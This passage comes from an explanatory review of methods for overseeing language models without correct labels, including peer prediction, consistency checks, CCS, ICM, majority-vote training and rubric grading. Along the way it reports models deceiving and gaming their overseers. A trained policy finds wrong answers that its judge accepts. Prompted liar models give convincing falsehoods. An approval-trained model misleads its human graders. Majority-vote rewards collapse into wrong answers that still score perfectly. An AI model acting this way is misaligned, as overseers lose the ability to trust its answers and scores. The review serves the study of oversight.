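The pairs were also fixed before training, so the policy could not write new answers and learn which ones scored highly. In Zhou's experiment, the policy used that feedback to find wrong answers that its judge would accept. Qiu and colleagues conclude that peer prediction is robust to optimisation pressure, but their experiment applied little of it. The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model, so there is no sign that it makes an honest model more accurate.

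### Why a weaker expert might do better

Another set of experiments tested whether scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. The experts had 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2 to 27 billion. In each experiment, the participants were copies of one model with different prompts. As the participants grew larger relative to the expert, peer-prediction scores became better at identifying honesty, and they still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger. Ordinary judges became worse, and did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

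Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out the answer alone, so the informant's testimony, true or false, makes little difference. A weak juror depends on the testimony, so an honest informant helps them more and a liar harms them more.

The detailed results are less regular. One test had only two participants, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model. The table shows how often the honest copy scored higher at each of two model sizes, compared with 50% by chance.

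| Expert | Participants with 7 billion parameters | Participants with 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 57.8% |

The smallest experts did well with large participants. But Qwen2.5-7B did about as well with participants 14 times smaller than itself as with ones its own size, and the 3B model was useless or worse in both columns. An expert's size alone does not predict whether it will work. Qiu and colleagues suggest testing several experts on tasks with known answers. An overseer would therefore need some labels to set up the method, though it otherwise needs none.

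The juror story also conflicts with the reward formula. If an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another, two answers always help to predict each other by the same amount. Both rewards equal:

log [P(both answers) / (P(one answer) × P(other answer))]

An ideal expert would therefore give the honest and the deceptive participant identical scores on every question in this test. The differences in the table must come from inconsistencies in a real model's forecasts or from details of the scoring. For example, the published algorithm also counts how well each answer predicts itself, which the proofs leave out. The scores may still be useful, but the theorems don't explain them or give a reason to expect the same results from a different expert.

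### When liars are not outnumbered

With more than two participants, an ideal expert can give different scores, but whether honest participants or liars score higher depends on how many are honest. If three are honest and one lies, the honest ones score higher as long as their answers predict one another better than they predict the lie. Under the same condition, three liars score higher than one honest participant. If two are honest and two lie, the pair whose answers predict each other better scores higher.

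The appendix reports results that fit this pattern. With Mistral-7B as the expert and four Llama participants, honest answers scored higher when one participant lied, but lies scored higher when two or three lied, so an overseer using those scores would have preferred the liars. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants scored higher when one or two of the four lied, and the results were mixed when three did.

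The researchers also tested what happens when one participant changes its behaviour while the others keep theirs. With SmolLM-360M, honesty then earned more on the whole, even in the groups where most participants lied. An equilibrium concerns this comparison, which matters for training. But an overseer who wants to rank systems needs honest ones to score above deceptive ones, and the theorems do not guarantee that.

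The researchers prompted each of these liars to give false but extremely convincing answers, then removed any passages that admitted the deception. The setup gave the liars no way to collude. If they had agreed on the same false answer, their lies would have been easier to predict from one another. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion.

Two more tests used less artificial groups. One had three honest and three deceptive participants from three model families, so neither a shared style nor an honest majority could explain the result. The other included the model that Wen and colleagues had trained to win approval, which had misled their human graders. Weaker experts again tended to identify deception better.

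An honest model can be wrong, so identifying deceptive participants is different from identifying wrong answers. The researchers also measured how strongly scores correlated with the correctness of individual answers from four models. The table gives the correlations.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135M | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360M | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
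| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones. The 7B judge did better than peer prediction with any expert, so an overseer with a judge of that size should probably use it if the participants can be trusted not to deceive it.

The paper attributes the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. That explains only part of the shortfall, since a bell-shaped score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with the label. It also doesn't explain the negative correlations. When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy over whole subjects, the correlation rose to about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but was near zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

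### Cheap signals that everyone shares

Respondents can also coordinate without talking to one another. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length, formatting and grammar. Glancing takes almost no effort, and everyone who does it sees the same thing.

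Suppose half the essays are long, and every grader answers yes only to the long ones. The graders then agree on every essay, and each answer earns ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats, compared with 0.19 for careful and honest grading. This can happen even if the forecasts are perfectly accurate, because essay length predicts the other graders' answers better than quality does.

Gao and colleagues proved that no method can rule this out if it uses only the respondents' reports, without prior information about how careful judgements are distributed. Suppose a method rewards careful judgements more than reports of some irrelevant feature. In another set of essays, the two could have swapped distributions, so that the irrelevant feature produces the better-rewarded pattern of answers. The operator sees only the answers and cannot distinguish the two cases. If careful grading takes more effort, respondents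 do better by reporting the irrelevant feature even when both earn the same reward.

Miller and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They suggested waiting until everyone has answered, then choosing at random whose report each person's forecast must predict. This makes it harder to collude with a particular person, but it does not help when everyone can see the same feature. They also suggested asking about each feature separately, such as a restaurant's food, decor and service, so that people have less reason to let their impression of the decor influence their report on the food.

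Gao and colleagues cite three experiments in which people answered truthfully and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers. Language models could coordinate this way without intending to. The judges in Zhou's panel all responded to plausibility, and training on a peer-prediction reward could strengthen a shared habit like this if the habit made answers easier to predict.

### Comparing answers across several tasks

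One reply is to give respondents many similar questions. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes this as the main alternative to asking people for predictions, as Prelec did, when the operator doesn't know how answers are correlated. In the simplest version, which Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced in 2013 for yes-or-no questions, respondents earn a point when they agree on the same question and lose one when their answers to different questions agree. On average, the reward is:

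agreement on the same question − agreement across different questions

Respondents who always say yes always agree, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. The two honest respondents in the earlier example earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The table compares this reward with the logarithmic one. The forecasts match what the respondents do in every row except the lone liar's, where they are based on honest answers.

| What the respondents do | Logarithmic reward | Multi-task reward |
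|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| One inverts every answer (liar's reward) | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| All always say yes | 0 | 0 |
| All invert every answer | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| All go by a shared, irrelevant feature | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Shnayder and colleagues extended the multi-task method to questions with more than two possible answers. No strategy earns a respondent more than answering honestly, and honest answers earn more than answers given without looking at the task. The basic version works with two respondents and three tasks if the operator knows which answers tend to occur together. With many tasks, the operator can estimate this from the answers.

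The guarantee assumes that each respondent has only one piece of information about each task. The last row of the table breaks that assumption because essay length is a second piece of information. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge Gao's objection on this point. Multi-task rewards prevent the loss from respondents who ignore the tasks, but not from respondents who all look at the wrong feature.

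A user's opinion can be an easy shared signal for a language model to follow, and sycophantic models often change a correct answer to match what the user seems to think. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained a model against this using the Bayesian Truth Serum as the reward. The model wrote a group of answers to the same prompt, which included a true-or-false question and the user's view, and these answers served as the respondents. Each answer came with a prediction of how the group would answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards answers that are more common than predicted, so giving in to the user earns little when the group predicts that nearly everyone will do it.

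After training, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The same kind of training with correct answers as the reward did equally well. So in practice the model does not always learn to follow a shared signal, at least when it usually knows the answer. The method restores the model's own belief, so it would presumably restore a mistaken belief too.

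The proofs were a poor guide to which rewards would reduce sycophancy. The original Truth Serum, whose guarantee requires a large group, reduced it, but two versions with guarantees for small groups did not. A simpler reward that gives more credit for agreement on a rare answer, and requires no predictions, also reduced it. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers mattered most, though they tested only four methods on one dataset.

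### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues prefer to check some answers against a trusted grade. For example, a teaching assistant might grade a random share of the essays. Students are then paid according to how closely their grades match the assistant's on those essays, and receive a flat payment for the others. This gives each student a reason to grade carefully, whatever the rest of the class does.

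Suppose a trusted grade agrees with a careful student's grade 80% of the time, and the multi-task rule sets the reward for checked answers. The student then earns 0.3 per checked essay by grading carefully and nothing by grading by length. If the effort of careful grading is equivalent to losing 0.06 per essay, the student breaks even when the assistant checks 20% of the essays, because 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

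Replacing the flat payment on the other essays with peer prediction does not reduce the number of checks needed. Under peer prediction, grading those essays by length earns 0.5, while grading them carefully earns only 0.3. The assistant would have to check 52% of the essays before a class that graded carefully did as well as one that graded by length. Gao and colleagues proved more generally that, given a suitable shared signal, all the peer-prediction methods they examined need at least as many checks as flat payments do.

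In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say they refute "or at least qualify" the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure how sensitive a respondent's score is to a small change in effort. Earlier work by two of them found that peer prediction can compete on this measure with checking 20% of tasks, among people who already work reasonably hard. This matters when a trusted grade costs much more than several ordinary ones.

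But Xu and colleagues assume that respondents truthfully report what they observe and that all of them put in the same effort. They ask how to keep careful graders careful, whereas Gao and colleagues ask how to stop a whole group from adopting a shortcut, so both can be right. For an overseer of language models, the shortcut is probably the greater worry, since models often share training data and make the same mistakes.

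A model learns nothing from a flat reward, so training with Gao and colleagues' method amounts to training only on the checked answers. An overseer with too few labels for that could train on peer-prediction scores and use the labels to test whether those scores follow correctness. Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.16 with their 7B experts. An overseer could clearly distinguish a correlation of that size from zero with about 400 labelled answers, but could easily miss it with 100.

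## Consistency checks on a model's own answers

An overseer with only one model can't compare its answers with another model's, but can ask it related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. If the model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance of failing, at least one forecast is wrong because the two should add up to 100%. Consistent forecasts can also be wrong. Forecasts of 90% for passing and 10% for failing add up to 100%, but both are far off if the bill's real chance of passing is 10%.

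### How much a contradiction proves

The size of a contradiction sets a minimum for the error. The first two forecasts add up to 120%, so whatever the true probability is, at least one of them is off by 10 points or more. The overseer cannot tell which one. The minimum for the consistent pair is zero, so the check doesn't limit how wrong those forecasts could be.

Betting offers another way to measure inconsistency. Suppose the model had to trade at its own odds. Someone could sell it a ticket for 70 cents that pays a dollar if the bill passes, and another for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the bill fails. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens, making 10 cents per ticket. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the forecasts break the rules of probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models*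 (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per one-dollar ticket. This profit always equals the minimum error, which is 10 points here.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed using contradictions to test systems whose answers nobody can check. One of its examples was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. Even a beginner can see that rotating a board without pawns does not change who is winning. On 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When the researchers searched for positions that would produce contradictions, they found up to nine times as many of the large ones. An overseer who tests a strong system only on random questions may therefore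 miss its worst errors.

They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. The table shows how often the answers strongly contradicted one another. For the last column, GPT-4 had to write the opposite question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
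| Records and totals over successive years | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The special prompt nearly removed the contradictions it targeted, but the other two checks did not improve. (The rise on Bayes' rule is five cases out of 51 and may be chance.) A developer who trains a model to pass a known list of checks could likewise get good scores on the list and no better forecasts elsewhere.

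### Whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate

Most of these questions were still open, so Fluri and colleagues could not compare consistency with accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. They ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, so a check is useful if more violations go with a higher score. The table gives the correlations for some of the checks, with violations measured by a betting measure like the one above.

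| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "And" check | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" check | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check takes three forecasts, such as the chance that a candidate wins the nomination, the chance that she wins the election if nominated, and the chance that she wins both. The first two multiplied together should equal the third. This check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but it was the best of ten checks and there were few forecasters, so the result may partly reflect chance. On the news questions, forecasters who did better on the negation check, the simplest of the ten, tended to be less accurate.

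The last row shows that a model's errors on MMLU, an ordinary exam, predicted its forecasting accuracy almost as well as all ten checks together did. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge. Their second measure, which compares violations with the noise expected from a forecaster that samples at random, did better, with overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. They also left out forecasters that did worse than someone who always answers 50%.

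A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks perfectly, including negation and paraphrase. Its answers are useless, but they don't distort the statistics as long as nobody trains models for consistency.

Andrews and Sarkar repeated the comparison with 15 newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked each model to forecast 14 logically related events about the stock's return on the following day, such as a rise of a certain size. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for the most consistent model to 0.199 for the least. The models ranked nearly the same by consistency as by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a roughly hundredfold difference in guaranteed profit corresponded to a modest difference in accuracy. The actual returns may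 also have been in some models' training data, which would distort their measured accuracy.

An overseer can use a consistency check to guess which of several models forecasts best, even for events years away, but not to tell how accurate that model is.

The results also depend on how the overseer asks. When GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, received all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. A model that sees the questions together can make its numbers add up without knowing anything more about the stock. Separate conversations are a harder test and are closer to how different users would ask. Irrelevant remarks increased inconsistency, and "my gut says the probability is around 70%" was among those that increased it most. Differences in prompts may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and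 nested events correctly.

### Removing the contradictions

Making contradictory forecasts consistent can remove some of their error. For the bill, the nearest consistent forecasts are 60% for passing and 40% for failing. This change slightly reduces the pair's average squared error, from 0.17 to 0.16 if the bill passes and from 0.37 to 0.36 if it fails. But someone who only uses the forecast for passing may be worse off, because if the bill passes, 60% was a less accurate forecast than the original 70%.

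Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions, reconciles the answers and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. The adjustment made its forecasts more consistent on the checks used to make it, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

In November 2026, Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They trained a smaller model to reconcile forecasts by GPT-5.1, which had access to news reports. They gave it each group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's forecast and reasoning for each question. The table compares this method with other ways of adjusting the forecasts. The last column covers sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100%.

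| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Prompting a model to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did less for accuracy than averaging ten forecasts, and one of them made accuracy worse. The reconciler's advantage depended on the reasoning behind the forecasts, and without that reasoning its improvement in Brier score shrank to 2.7%. When two forecasts disagree, the reasons behind them can indicate which one should change.

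The reconciler also learned from the real outcomes of past questions, so its success is not evidence that an overseer can gain as much accuracy without labels. There is some evidence that training for accuracy improves consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on outcomes alone reduced contradictions, although it did not reward consistency. This makes sense because correct probabilities are always consistent with one another, although a consistent set can still be wrong.

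### Looking for truth inside the model

Some researchers use consistency to find answers as well as to test them. They assume that a model may have learned which statements are true even if its answers don't always reflect this, and that true statements have a structure one can search for.

The best-known early method is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It works on a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads a text:

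1. Take a question and make two versions, one ending in "yes" and one in "no".
2. Record the activations for both versions of every question.
3. Subtract the average "yes" activation from each "yes" version and the average "no" activation from each "no" version, so that the words themselves no longer distinguish the two groups.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true.

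No labels enter the training. If p₁ and p₂ are the probe's probabilities for the "yes" and "no" versions, training minimises the average of:

loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [min(p₁, p₂)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, which would satisfy the first term. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero.

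The loss is the same whether a probe assigns 1 to true statements and 0 to false ones or the reverse, just as agreement among graders is unchanged if they all reverse their verdicts. Someone therefore has to decide whether the probe is tracking truth or falsehood.

A more serious difficulty is that the two versions differ in properties other than truth. If a question mentions that Alice thinks the answer is yes, one version agrees with her and the other doesn't, so a probe for Alice's opinion also has a loss of zero. Farquhar and colleagues showed this failure in 2023.

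### Internal Coherence Maximization

In June 2025, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method that searches over labels instead of activations. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for a set of true-or-false labels that a pretrained model, one with no further training as an assistant, finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is:

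score = α × Σ log P(this label | its question and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum, called mutual predictability, is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can detect. The number α sets the weight of this sum relative to contradictions. Simple logical rules define what counts as a contradiction. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem cannot both be correct, and response A cannot be better than B while B is better than A.

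Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds the set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, with a strong preference for one that is logically related to those already labelled. It may also pick an old example again.
3. Show the model the other labelled examples and give the new one the label it considers most likely.
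4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the best.
5. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, sometimes keep it anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on.

Step 5 resembles simulated annealing, a standard search technique, and helps the search recover from poor early choices. Even when the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. After the search, they trained the model on the resulting labels.

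"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" tested ICM on Llama models with four kinds of judgement: whether a solution to a GSM8K problem is correct, whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true, which of two responses in the Alpaca dataset is more helpful and harmless, and which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives accuracy on test examples.

| Source of training labels | Maths solutions | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Blog authors |
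|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – | 80.5% |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% | 77.0% |
| CCS, for comparison | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% | – |

Training on ICM's labels came within about a percentage point of the accuracy from training on correct labels. On Alpaca, ICM beat human labels, but those came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were the majority view of four. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time. The comparison between ICM and CCS gives CCS an advantage, because the researchers used the correct answers to choose its best layer and direction.

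The result also held at a larger scale. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's ordinary human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. However, those scores came from another reward model, so both assistants may have benefited from errors that reward models share.

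Logical consistency mostly served to rule out trivial solutions, and mutual predictability accounted for the rest of the method's performance. Removing the consistency rules lowered accuracy only a little on TruthfulQA. They were essential on Alpaca, because without them the search nearly always gave every example the same label, which made the labels easy to predict but useless.

ICM's labels worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors also follow a pattern, which is good for test accuracy but risky if a policy later trains against a reward model that has learned the pattern.

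ICM can only find a concept that the model already connects with the task. To show this, the researchers pretended to prefer poems about the sun. They built pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun", counted that poem as the better one, and asked ICM to label each pair. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the prompt or the model's concept of good poetry pointed to the sun. Human labels would have revealed the preference. An overseer whose standards are unusual or unfamiliar to the model therefore can't expect ICM to discover them.

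### Coherence as a form of regularization

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, January 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why labels that predict one another should be true. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability a model gives the whole set when it predicts each answer from the ones before it. ICM is a closely related method that predicts each answer from all the others.

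The most coherent set of answers may not include the most likely answer to each question. In one example, 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on fries, but only 17.5% do both. Mayonnaise is less popular on each food, but 30% of people put it on both, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair.

A coherent set also has a short description, because a good compression program needs few bits for something it can predict. This connects coherence with regularization, the practice of preferring simple explanations so that a model does not merely memorise its training data. If a set of answers takes L bits to describe and one checks N randomly chosen answers against correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ:

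|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on the checked ones| ≤ √[(2L + 1.44 + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 15 percentage points for a description of 20 bits and 32 points for 100 bits. With no labels, the formula gives no limit, so it does not explain on its own how a method without labels can succeed. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues argue that the supervision is already in the pretrained model, which learned from a vast amount of human text. They prove that a model closer to the true distribution of answers gives a better worst-case guarantee, but only when δ is very small. They present the step from this result to optimising coherence alone as a conjecture.

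An overseer who checks answers for coherence is therefore relying on the pretrained model's knowledge, and presumably on its misconceptions too. The researchers expect most coherent falsehoods to conflict with something in the training data, but they leave open whether such conflicts are enough to identify the truth.

In their small experiments, a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K questions, using its other answers as examples. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. The best round averaged 46%, but identifying that round requires labels. In early attempts, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was coherent and wrong. To prevent this, the researchers drew half of the new answers using the original examples instead of the revised ones.

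### Three stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that the usual test sets make unsupervised elicitation methods look better than they are. In those sets, truth tends to be the most prominent difference between examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

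They tested CCS and a similar probe that uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the direction in which data vary most. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less computation. It labels examples repeatedly, each time showing the model its own previous labels, and earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tried easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on easy questions with known answers and applies it to the hard task. Here the easy task was to pick the larger of two numbers. All the methods used Llama models that had to judge without writing out any reasoning.

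**Features more prominent than truth.** In one test, researchers took pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a sentence in which a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two.

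Another test used statements by politicians and others that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. An overseer without the fact-checkers' ratings would see a consistent classification and could easily mistake it for a classification by truth.

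**Unbalanced data.** An overseer looking for rare misconduct will have mostly innocent examples. This might be a problem for CCS because it subtracts averages. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "yes" version is false and every "no" version is true, so subtracting the averages should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. Surprisingly, CCS and PCA did as well or better when all the GSM8K solutions were wrong, but significantly worse when all were right.

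The methods did worse on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. A method's score was how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard generalization exceeded 0.75. That method does not train on these sequences, so the imbalance cannot affect it. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

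The last dataset mixed GSM8K maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as views on the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths solutions. The figure would be 50% if a method scored both kinds of text alike, and close to 100% if it was confident only about maths. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the work, reports that the repeated-labelling method marked all politically liberal answers as correct. Some of the other methods had learned to tell maths from politics.

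They then tried two remedies. The first combined many probes, weighted by how well they agreed with one another, in the hope that at least some of them tracked truth. The second added the easy labelled task, either in training the probe or in choosing the weights. Only combined PCA probes favoured factual correctness over political leaning on the fact-checked statements. On a similar test with offensive comments, where the prompt asked about sexual content, they still tended to follow the more prominent feature, general toxicity. No remedy worked reliably across all three challenges.

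The study may even overstate how well some of the methods work. The researchers used correct labels to choose which layer of the model to probe and which end of a probe's scale meant "true", and an overseer without labels could do neither. On the other hand, they did not fine-tune models on the labels the methods produced, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues did, and mixing maths with politics is artificial. In real use, an overseer would still have no sign of these failures, because each method produces confident labels even when it fails, and a good result on GSM8K does not rule out a bad one on political statements.

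### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A simpler kind of consistency is agreement among repeated answers to the same question. When a language model solves a maths problem many times, its most common answer is usually more accurate than a single attempt. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses the most common answer to train the model. The model answers each question many times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model can therefore train on the test questions without seeing the correct answers.

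Training a model to always give its most common answer can make it more accurate. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, the right answer is its most common one and appears in half of its attempts. On the other 40, the right answer appears in a tenth of its attempts, and some wrong answer is more common. Its accuracy on a single attempt is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%. After the training, its accuracy is 60%.

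The gain comes entirely from the first 60 questions. On the other 40, accuracy falls from 10% to zero, and the model now gives the same wrong answer every time it attempts a given question. Its attempts agree on all 100 questions, so the reward is perfect, and an overseer who trusted the reward would think the model was always right.

When the vote picks a wrong answer, most of the rewards can still be correct at first. Suppose that out of 64 attempts, ten share the most common wrong answer, four are right, and 50 give various other wrong answers. Those 50 correctly receive no reward, so 50 of the 64 rewards match what a real answer key would have given. This agreement disappears as the attempts converge on the wrong answer.

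Zuo and colleagues more than doubled the accuracy of a Qwen maths model on AIME 2024. The trained model surpassed the original model's majority vote, which it could not have done just by giving the same most common answers more often. Training must have changed the most common answer on some questions, perhaps because what the model learned on one problem helped with another. Results with Qwen models need some caution, though. Wen, Ankner and colleagues point out that these models have improved on benchmarks even with random rewards, while Llama models have not. They attribute the Qwen improvements to test questions in the training data.

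Longer training can undo the gains. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found that a majority-vote reward at first worked about as well as rewards based on correct answers. With further training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which guarantees that all its attempts agree. Because the answer key comes from the model's current answers, each shift towards a wrong answer also shifts the key, and there are no known correct answers to reverse the drift. The majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe went wrong in the same way.

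Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One is to take the votes from a fixed earlier version of the model, so the answer key doesn't change during training. Such votes can also help teach a model when to abstain, but they include the earlier version's mistakes, which the model will learn. A second way is to train on easier questions, where the most common answer is more often right. A third is to stop training early, which requires a small set of labelled questions to detect when accuracy begins to fall.

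An overseer without any labels could notice if a model gave the same answer to every question, because unrelated maths problems should not all have the same answer. It is much harder to notice a model that repeats a different wrong answer for each question, since its attempts at each question agree just as they would if the answer were right.

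## Grading against a rubric

A majority vote only works on answers that can match. Two good pieces of medical advice may have hardly a sentence in common, so for such work developers often give the grader a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria with a weight for each. The grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the answer earns their share of the total weight:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

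Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained language models on medical and science questions with this kind of reward. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours, given his blood results. Suppose a model replies that the full deficit is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), and that doctors should give half, 390 mEq, because correcting acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table shows how this reply scores, with the criteria shortened.

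| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | Yes |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | 0.7 | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and all his blood values | 0.7 | No |
| Notes that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | No |
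| Mentions the risks of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes |

The reply scores 3.3 out of 5.3, a reward of 0.62. A reply that gave the wrong dose but met every other criterion would score 0.81, while one that gave only the right dose, which is all the user asked for, would score 0.19.

### How part of the key reaches the grader

The 150 mEq figure comes from a reference answer, which supports it only by referring to clinical guidelines in general. Gunjal and colleagues had a stronger language model read each question with its reference answer and write the rubric. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, then saw the rubric but not the reference answer. It could still reject 390 mEq without knowing any medicine, because the rubric included the 150 mEq figure. If that figure is wrong, the grader will repeat the mistake. An overseer told that a grader worked "without a reference answer" should therefore ask who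 wrote the rubric and what they based it on.

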